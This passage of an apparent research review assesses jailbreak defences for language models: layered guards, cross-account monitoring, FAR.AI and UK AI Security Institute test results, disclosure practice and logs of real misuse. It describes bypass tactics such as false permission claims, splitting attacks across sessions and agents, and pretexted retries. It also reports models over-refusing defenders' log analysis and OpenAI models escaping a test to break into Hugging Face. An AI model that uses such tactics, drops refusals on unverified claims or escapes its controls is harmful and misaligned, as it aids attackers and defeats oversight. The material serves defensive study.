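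Modifying the prompt helped least. Two optimised safety texts, which the system adds to every prompt, each reduced attacks by only about 2%. The best pair of methods reduced attacks by 30.5%, but by only 21.9% in the reverse order. A sequence of three methods reduced attacks by 27.6% and caused the greatest loss of usefulness of any combination in this group, 17.6%.

Luo and Han measured usefulness by having a language model compare the guarded system's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers. They recommend three combinations for different needs.

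| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Loss of usefulness | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt guards | 86.7% | 9.6% | None |
| Two prompt guards, two exchange guards | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two prompt guards, a safety reminder, three exchange guards | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 seconds |

The smallest combination lost the most usefulness because its prompt guard, WildGuard, blocked many ordinary instructions. Adding layers doesn't always increase over-refusal if the developer chooses them carefully. The last step up, from four guards to five plus a reminder, halved the remaining attacks but more than quadrupled the delay.

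The combinations also worked on two newer small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where they reduced attacks by 85% to 100%. But the two larger combinations blocked 7% to 8% of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, compared with 1.2% for the two prompt guards and none without defences. This reverses the ranking from the first usefulness test. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of harmless requests its customers send to choose the combination that interferes with them least.

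CASCADE has three limits that matter for a defender. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked on unguarded models and did not adapt them to the guards, so the reductions they measured are probably larger than they would be against a determined attacker. They also tested only single messages. Finally, they left out the leading commercial models, partly because attacks almost never succeeded on them in trial runs, which left too little to measure.

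### Hiding verdicts and monitoring many requests

In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues beat layered pipelines one layer at a time. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search for a way past Anthropic's deployed classifiers took about 660,000 queries and raised many flags. Defenders can respond by revealing less with each refusal and looking for patterns across many requests.

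The first response is to hide which layer blocked a request. Anthropic's final system helps with this by combining the probe's and the classifier's scores into one verdict, so attackers learn little about either from a refusal. Hiding more than that can harm honest users. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic didn't tell users when its safeguards for AI development had affected their requests. The company explained, in a statement quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes longer. It then reversed the decision, called it "the wrong tradeoff" and began to tell users about each switch to another model. A reasonable compromise is to tell users that a safeguard intervened and what subject it concerns, without giving a score or naming the stage.

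The second response is to track flags across exchanges. A classifier that judges each exchange separately treats an attacker's ten-thousandth attempt like the first. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, but repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. If only one query in ten had raised a flag, the search would still have produced 66,000 flags, and an attacker would have needed 660 accounts under a rule that closed each account after 100 flags. The institute concluded that improving the classifiers alone may not be enough, and it recommends monitoring traffic in batches.

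An attacker with many accounts can keep each one below such a limit, so the operator also has to compare accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested this on a different problem, the copying of a model by collecting its answers. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught essentially none of the campaigns spread over many accounts. A monitor that checked all accounts together caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. But no monitor of this kind can detect a campaign whose queries follow the same pattern as those of real users.

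Searching for a jailbreak should be easier to detect than copying one, because a search triggers classifiers that ordinary users rarely trigger. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, 1,000 ordinary requests produce an average of 0.5 refusals, while 1,000 requests from a search produce about 100 if one in ten is flagged. Misuse that never triggers a classifier is harder to detect. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who divides a cyberattack into tasks that look harmless and gives each one to an AI agent through a different account. A monitor that checks one task at a time has little to flag, so the defence has to keep information from earlier requests and connect them.

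To compare requests over time, the operator must store them, and this can discourage outside testing. Some of the organisations that wanted to evaluate Fable 5 withheld their confidential test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

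## Outside tests of deployed models

A developer that tests its own safeguards chooses the attacks, the questions and what counts as a success. Outside testers can try the same attacks on several companies' services and compare the results, although they usually can't tell which safeguard stopped an attack. FAR.AI made such a comparison in July 2026 for its AI Security Leaderboard.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

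Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques from published research, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request alone, and the other 44 are added to those. Even with limits on which techniques can go together, they combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team tested 1,500 of these, drawing 1,000 at random. One experienced tester built the other 500 from techniques that tend to work.

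The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests state a harmful aim openly. The rest ask for technical details with little innocent use, and outside experts reviewed these, though they agreed less about chemistry and explosives. When the team asked the four models to classify the requests in plain form, the services labelled as harmful or blocked all but one, a request about explosives that Grok 4.5 passed. The successful attacks therefore got answers to requests that the models could recognise as harmful when asked plainly.

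Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. They then tried it on 24 new requests and kept it if it worked on at least half. In the last round, they tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as universal if it reached FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

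| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | estimated above $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. A newer version isn't always safer. The number of the expert's attacks that were universal for biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four domains.

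The $58 and $278 are averages: the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI also estimates the cost of finding just one jailbreak, using a formula that discounts near-copies. Depending on the domain, this estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The two methods can give different answers about where a model is weakest. Cyberattacks were Grok's cheapest domain by the average, at $24 according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but the most expensive by the other estimate, of the four domains in which Grok failed at all. Presumably many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on one idea, or only just passed the threshold.

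FAR.AI based a Minimal Standard for Safeguards on the same techniques. Under this standard, no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks should reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. If a model fails, attackers can break it with techniques that other companies already block, so FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services. Meeting the standard doesn't show that a model is secure. Developers can train a model against the published attacks, which can leave it open to others. FAR.AI has held some attacks back and plans to revise the standard.

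### What zero successes can show

The $14,000 floor comes from a standard calculation, the rule of three. Suppose that a share f of all possible attacks would be universal on some model. The chance that 1,000 attacks drawn at random all fail is

(1 − f)^1000 ≈ e^(−1000f)

The chance of finding no working attack falls to 5% when 1000f equals −ln(0.05), or about 3. So if more than 0.3% of attacks worked, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. At 0.3%, an attacker who picks attacks at random needs about 333 tries on average to find one that works. FAR.AI used a number of this kind in its cost formula and got $14,200.

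That figure is the same for every model and domain in which the random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show that Fable 5 is harder to break than Grok in biology. It mostly reflects the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the floor would have doubled with no change in the model. Since 0.3% of 10⁸ is 300,000, the random search could also have missed a great many universal jailbreaks among the combinations nobody tried. The 500 failures of the expert's attacks are better evidence that these two models are strong, because the same attacks worked so often on the other two.

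The grader missed 23.6% of the harmful answers that human reviewers found. If it misses answers at random at that rate, a jailbreak that works on every request will score about 76% on average, barely above the threshold, and will fall below the threshold about a third of the time. A jailbreak that works on 90% of requests will usually fall below it. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

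In biology the grader missed a third of harmful answers, so even a perfect jailbreak would pass only about one time in twelve. This could be part of the reason the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any model, though ten of the expert's attacks did pass in biology on Grok 4.3. Human reviewers found no successful jailbreak in 200 randomly chosen replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which supports the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI without relying on the grader.

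Those zeros count universal jailbreaks, not harmful answers. FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave a harmful answer at least once to one request out of 360, Grok 4.5 did so for 15, and Fable 5 did so for none.

### Where the safeguards were

FAR.AI also recorded how often each service blocked a plain request before the model answered, which shows where each company had placed its outer layers. The table lists those rates with the estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak.

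| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro: plain requests blocked | Cost | Grok 4.5: plain requests blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 99% | above $14,200 | 82% | above $14,200 |
| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyberattacks | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology was the only domain where both services blocked most plain requests, and the only one where random search failed on both. This is decent evidence that outer layers help, since the underlying model is the same in every row, although the grader's high miss rate in biology weakens it. A partial filter seems to have helped much less. Grok blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests, but chemistry was still its easiest domain to break by this estimate.

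Defences that act after a request reaches the model can also stop jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about 1% of plain chemistry requests before the model answered and still had no universal jailbreak for chemistry, so its trained refusals or the monitors that run while it writes must have stopped the attacks. Fable 5 blocked every plain request in all five domains before the model answered, so its result may be weak evidence of how well the model itself refuses.

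The leaderboard does not measure over-refusal, so a service that refused every request would rank first. This matters particularly for Fable 5, whose biology filter is deliberately broad.

### What the expert knew

Some techniques made attacks less successful. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random attacks with and without each technique. Five techniques that the expert favoured all raised the success rate, and five that the expert left out lowered it or made no difference. The expert therefore did better partly by leaving out techniques that didn't help. Because the random search included these techniques freely, it underestimates what a modestly informed attacker could achieve.

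The agreement between the two searches is more useful to the defender. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini by how often random attacks succeeded, then by how often the expert's did. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order. The expert attacked the same weak domains more effectively but didn't find weaknesses elsewhere. A developer can therefore use a cheap automated test to learn where its safeguards are weak, without first hiring a specialist. However, ten pairs from two poorly defended models is a small sample, and the correlation can't show whether this would hold for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where neither search found anything to rank.

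FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which revise an input based on how the target responds, because they cost too much to run across so many attacks and requests. It also tested models only in chat, without the tools that an AI agent uses. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

### From minutes to hours

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute adapt their attacks to each system, which FAR.AI's did not, and the institute records how long they need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding and applying a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert ten minutes on the first system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the second. The institute has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the answers they produce are nearly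 as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The fortyfold rise comes from comparing only two systems, and part of it may reflect a single fix. The ten-minute attack was already public, so a developer that blocked it would have forced the testers to invent a new one, which takes hours even against a mediocre defence. But the testers' own skill probably hides some of the improvement. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's testing team, called time a rough measure in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* and said that the team builds more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. With its older methods, the team might have needed even longer to break the second system.

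Protection also varies widely within the same period, both by type of request and by company. Davies reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, a jailbreak could take 30 minutes on one and five hours on another. FAR.AI later found a similar divide between companies, by a very different method.

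More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. The evidence fits that conclusion, but the institute did not measure effort directly.

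By spring 2026, strong protection may have been spreading beyond biology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times reprint from that May, reports that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is far longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology, but the systems and requests differed.

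### How a model can pass one test and fail the other

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the institute found some for cyberattacks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6. These results can both be right, because FAR.AI never changed its attacks in response to a refusal, while the institute's testers could keep adjusting an attack that nearly worked, using inside information from OpenAI.

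A skilled person might therefore spend less than the $14,000 floor. Seven hours of an expert's time would cost that much only at $2,000 an hour. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, doesn't treat the zeros as proof of security. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

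Conversations of several turns can also change the result. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco had got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. "Fully resistant" is a much stricter standard than FAR.AI's, because a single harmful answer is enough to fail it, even if the model has no universal jailbreaks.

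Together, these tests suggest that the best-defended services now stop ready-made combinations of known techniques, but that experts who can adapt their attacks still get through in hours or days. Less well-defended services don't reliably stop even the ready-made combinations.

### One jailbreak on 23 models

An independent researcher tested a single jailbreak, which combined techniques that had been public for years, on 23 models from seven companies. The test used 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and an answer counted only if an automated grader gave it the highest possible score. The researcher published the results, but not the prompt, by September 2026.

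The jailbreak worked on 84% to 100% of requests to the nine most vulnerable models, which included several open-weight ones. It worked on every request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, but on no requests to three newer Claude models. Anthropic had improved its training and its classifiers in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A biologist who read some of the answers from Gemini and Grok found scientific errors and gaps, but also extensive detail on high-risk subjects.

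Letting a model reason for longer had very uneven effects.

| Model | Success with little or no reasoning | Success with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 99% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17% | 30% |

Kimi K3 usually identified the input as a jailbreak in its reasoning. The older Gemini models seem to have accepted it at once and used the extra reasoning to write a more detailed harmful answer. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that models often settle on refusing or complying very early. Reasoning helps if the model uses it to question the request, which developers can't assume.

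Content blocking was just as uneven. The researcher counted empty replies as a sign that an outer layer had blocked the request, a method that misses services that send a refusal message instead. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned nothing for 64% of the jailbroken requests at minimal reasoning and for all of them at high reasoning. Its one apparent failure was probably a grading error. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no empty replies and still gave no harmful answers. The Grok models blocked 30% to 41% of the plain requests but none of the same requests inside the jailbreak. A filter's block rate on plain requests is therefore poor evidence that it will stop a jailbreak.

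The jailbreak made one model, Claude Opus 4.6, more careful. The model answered 15 of the plain requests, mostly on the grounds that the information was widely known, but none of them when they were placed inside the jailbreak.

A test with one jailbreak can't rank models, however. Grok 4.5, the weakest model in FAR.AI's test, gave only one harmful answer in the 23-model test, and that answer was incomplete. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, may have blocked this jailbreak, though it hasn't confirmed that. The two tests also gave different results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With little reasoning, it answered 26 of the 29 cyberattack requests in the 23-model test, a much higher share than in any other domain. But FAR.AI estimated that, of the four domains in which it could break the model, cyberattacks were the most expensive. Which domain looks weakest depends partly on the attack and partly on how the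 testers phrase their requests.

### The models of late 2026

OpenAI and Google have released new flagship models since FAR.AI's test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI systems, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. The gap between the two companies is smaller in these figures than in FAR.AI's July test, but this doesn't show that it has narrowed, because Gray Swan counts every successful attempt while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work across most of a domain.

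Attempts to break a model don't all have the same chance of success. If they did, and were independent, a 2.9% success rate would give an attacker even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages to the models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. With equal chances, someone who sent 200 messages would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some of the others may have sent very few messages, but the successes clearly came from a skilled or persistent minority. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

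Safeguards can also become stricter or looser after a test, so a result from launch day can soon be out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, on models from ten developers. Most results barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% within days.

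A test that used only harmful requests would not have shown that change in over-refusal. An index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), gives models credit for answering harmless questions as well as for refusing harmful ones. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques.

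### Who repairs a jailbreak

Developers can quickly fix a weakness that an invited tester finds before release. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October about the missing refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and received a repaired version on 6 November, eleven days before the model's release.

Someone who finds a jailbreak after release without such an invitation may have nobody to report it to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the options in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme. In October 2025,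 Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including signs that the model would give step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so users should report bad answers through the product rather than a bug-reporting programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. They probably have the stronger argument. Even a fix that takes months can't start until the developer knows about the attack, and Google's feedback button has no place to describe a method that works across thousands of requests. Google has a point about long-term work, though, because close variants of an attack may still work after a quick patch.

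The non-disclosure agreements have a purpose, since criminals can use a jailbreak that is published before the developer fixes it. But the agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise restrict much more than that. Anthropic's requires researchers to get its consent before disclosing even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. This matters because attacks can work on several companies' models, as the 23-model test showed. The researcher behind that test began contacting developers in September 2025. Some fixed the weakness, while others later released new models that still had it.

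Outside pressure seems to affect how open a company is. The US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, after a reported jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic then set up a separate channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and it hasn't offered the same terms for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

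Developers also decide for themselves how serious a report is, often by rules they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its models withstand outside testing has a reason to rate a jailbreak as minor. Gleave says that companies listen to FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, but that even then they dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both report jailbreaks and would benefit from better terms, but the programme rules they quote support much of their case.

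A common scale would at least make such disputes easier to settle. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, much as security teams already rate software flaws.

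Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and give the job to an independent clearing house. It would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once and allow publication after a fixed period. Computer security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. A clearing house would still depend on companies to make the repairs, but it could publish how long each repair takes, which no developer does now.

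## Records of real misuse

Unlike testers, who attack a model to find out what it can withstand, attackers only want an answer, and records of real misuse suggest that many of them make little effort to get one. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, analyses prompt logs from attackers' own machines. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save what the user types, and some hackers had accidentally left these logs exposed online, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explained.

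Talos found that attackers usually just told the model they had permission, claiming to own the target or to be taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty. Some saved such a claim in a file that the tool reads in every session, so they didn't have to repeat it. Others split risky work across sessions and files, or described hostile steps in neutral words. Talos found no encodings or other elaborate techniques.

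A single claim could reverse a model's judgement. One model called a user's plan for a mass mailing "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up with the sender. When the user said, without evidence, that the addresses came from former members of the user's own site, the model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for data files that pointed to other companies.

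Other refusals came too late. A user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to test a home network under heavy traffic, and later appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The model objected increasingly strongly, but it had already written the basic tool. Refusals were also inconsistent. In one operator's 64 sessions, the assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but elsewhere it began attacking passwords after only a short claim of ownership.

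### Why a plain excuse was often enough

The logs show that many attackers need neither combinations nor retries, which seems to contradict the idea that attackers turn to them when simple jailbreaks fail. But this has a lot to do with the subject, because in computer security the same action can be routine maintenance or a crime, depending on who owns the target. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the AI company Scale, gives the example of a port scanner, which both security teams and attackers use to find the open entry points on a network.

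A model can't check whether a server belongs to the person who claims it. An honest tester would write the same sentence as a criminal, so neither safety training nor a classifier can use the text to distinguish them. A developer could train the model to reject all such claims, but it would then refuse honest testers too. Claiming ownership should be much less useful for requests with no innocent version, such as help making a chemical weapon.

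Simple forms of retrying and combining appear in the records. In one of the Talos cases, the attacker sometimes got a resistant model to continue just by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty. Google describes an attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system and got a safety response. The attacker then presented the request as a competition exercise, got useful help, and kept using the same pretext for several weeks.

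The one record of a systematic search comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes AI companies that secretly trained their own models on Claude's answers. One of them sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. As with universal jailbreaks, a long search is worth the effort if the attacker can reuse the result.

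The two kinds of record are consistent if attackers work only as hard as refusals force them to. Claiming permission takes almost no effort, so attackers have reason to try it first. Anthropic tries to block the extraction of reasoning no matter who asks, so attackers have little choice but to search for a method that works. This explanation rests on few cases, but it fits them better than the view that real attackers don't combine techniques or retry.

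### What the logs leave out

The Talos logs come from people careless enough to expose their own files. Someone who spends weeks developing a jailbreak probably also protects or deletes the record of it, so the logs probably underrepresent elaborate attacks. They also can't show how often attacks succeed, because an attacker who gave up after one refusal would have left little record.

These records also provide almost no evidence about biological or chemical weapons. The logs come from tools that people mostly use for programming, and Talos was studying cybercrime. These hackers got help easily, but a plain excuse may not work in biology, where developers' safeguards are often strictest.

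Anthropic's report includes five biological cases, though it covers only misuse that the company detected. In two, its classifiers blocked the most dangerous work on its stronger models, and the users turned to other models. In the other three, the classifiers interfered little or not at all. Anthropic designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and says they can't reliably identify an expert's intentions from highly technical requests. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm.

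### What developers have detected

In the 20 months to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its models refused openly malicious requests, so one Russian-speaking malware developer asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given this developer abilities unavailable from public sources.

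In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse. Four in five of the 832 had misused Claude Code. The share that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The scores measure how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded.

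In its later report, covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos. All the cyber cases involved its less capable models, which have weaker safeguards. That is encouraging, but Fable had been on general release for less than three months when the period ended. Anthropic also can't report misuse it didn't notice, so none of these figures measure how common misuse is.

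### Work split across sessions

Splitting an attack into small tasks causes classifiers more trouble than any other technique in these records. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack roughly thirty organisations. An archived copy of the company's account, mbgsec's *Full report* (2025), explains that the group's software broke each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Talos describes a similar system, Hephaestus, with more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused anything.

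People also split work across sessions by hand. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

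Even a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together can't detect such a plan, because no single exchange contains it. Making the classifier stricter would mostly block honest programmers who need the same pieces of code.

A system that keeps records of earlier sessions can add up weak signals. Suppose a fragment of an attack has a 5% chance of raising a minor flag, and an ordinary programming task has a 1% chance. One flag is weak evidence, but over 1,000 tasks an attacker would raise about 50 flags and an ordinary user about 10. If the flags are independent, a rule that sends every account with 25 or more flags to a human reviewer would catch almost all such attackers and almost no ordinary users. It would also catch many professional security testers, whose work looks like an attacker's, so the reviewer still has to find out who is using each account.

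OpenAI says this is why it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. But one account does not always correspond to one person. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* reports that malware developers, in a campaign OpenAI called ScopeCreep, used temporary email addresses to open accounts and used each account for only one session. A reviewer looking at one account at a time would have had almost nothing to compare. Anthropic found an account used to resell access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also describes a political hacker who used stolen access keys for a month and mixed this traffic with that of the keys' rightful owners.

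Reviewing conversations across sessions also requires stored data, and one platform in Anthropic's biological cases accessed Claude through a service that kept no record of them.

Evidence from other companies can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

Bans do not always keep people out for long. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform, its operator was back within days. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba had used to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. These operations were well organised and had a supply of new accounts, so a ban set them back little. A ban may be a bigger obstacle for the amateurs in the Talos logs.

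### Moving to another model

Attackers can also switch models when one refuses. A Spanish-speaking hacker in the Talos logs spent a long time trying to persuade a model to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to one that didn't refuse. That model did the work quickly, and in at least one case the hacker's agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users. The operator of the biology platform wrote software that sent more permissive models the prompts Claude would refuse. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

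Scale's figures show how much an attacker can gain by switching models. In September 2026, Scale sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of cyber misuse and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A response counted as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of prompts, or about 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts each.

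These rates come from single messages, so they don't measure how the models handle a task split across many messages. A language model judged the responses, but grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 1% and 44%. Attackers refused by the best-defended models can often get an answer elsewhere, sometimes from another closed model.

An attacker who uses an open-weight model instead of a leading closed one gets a less capable model, but the gap is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models match the cyber ability that closed models had four to seven months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Removing the refusals from a large open-weight model may also damage its other abilities, according to the Combating Terrorism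 Center's *Guardrails Under Test*.

Whether an attacker can get around a safeguard by switching models therefore depends on how good a model the attack needs. Flooding a website with traffic doesn't take the best model available, but expert biology takes a strong one. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals could get help only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block such requests. Anthropic estimated that this help was mostly clerical, and far less than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, but the estimate is believable because older models are limited in biology.

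### The cost to legitimate defenders

Safeguards can drive defenders, as well as attackers, to other models. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when its security team tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, they blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

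Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* uses the case to argue that safeguards slow down defenders while attackers simply choose a model that doesn't refuse. It says the switch delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost, but reports that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It also wrote that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test with their safeguards deliberately relaxed. The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but it doesn't show how criminals get past them.

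Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a model they control as a fallback. Hugging Face could switch quickly because running open-weight models is its business, but most companies lack the staff and hardware to do the same. Developers can reduce refusals of legitimate requests by testing for them. Oathout and colleagues count such refusals as failures, and write four versions of the same topic to check that a model becomes more cautious only as the risk rises.

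When the attacker and the defender send the same text, as they did here, better testing won't help, and the operator needs to know who is asking. Anthropic now directs riskier security work on its most capable models through a verification programme, so that it doesn't rely on unchecked claims of permission. A company has to join before an attack, since it can't wait for approval while an intruder is in its network. Such programmes attract criminals too, and Anthropic reports that some groups have already tried to use them to reach restricted models.
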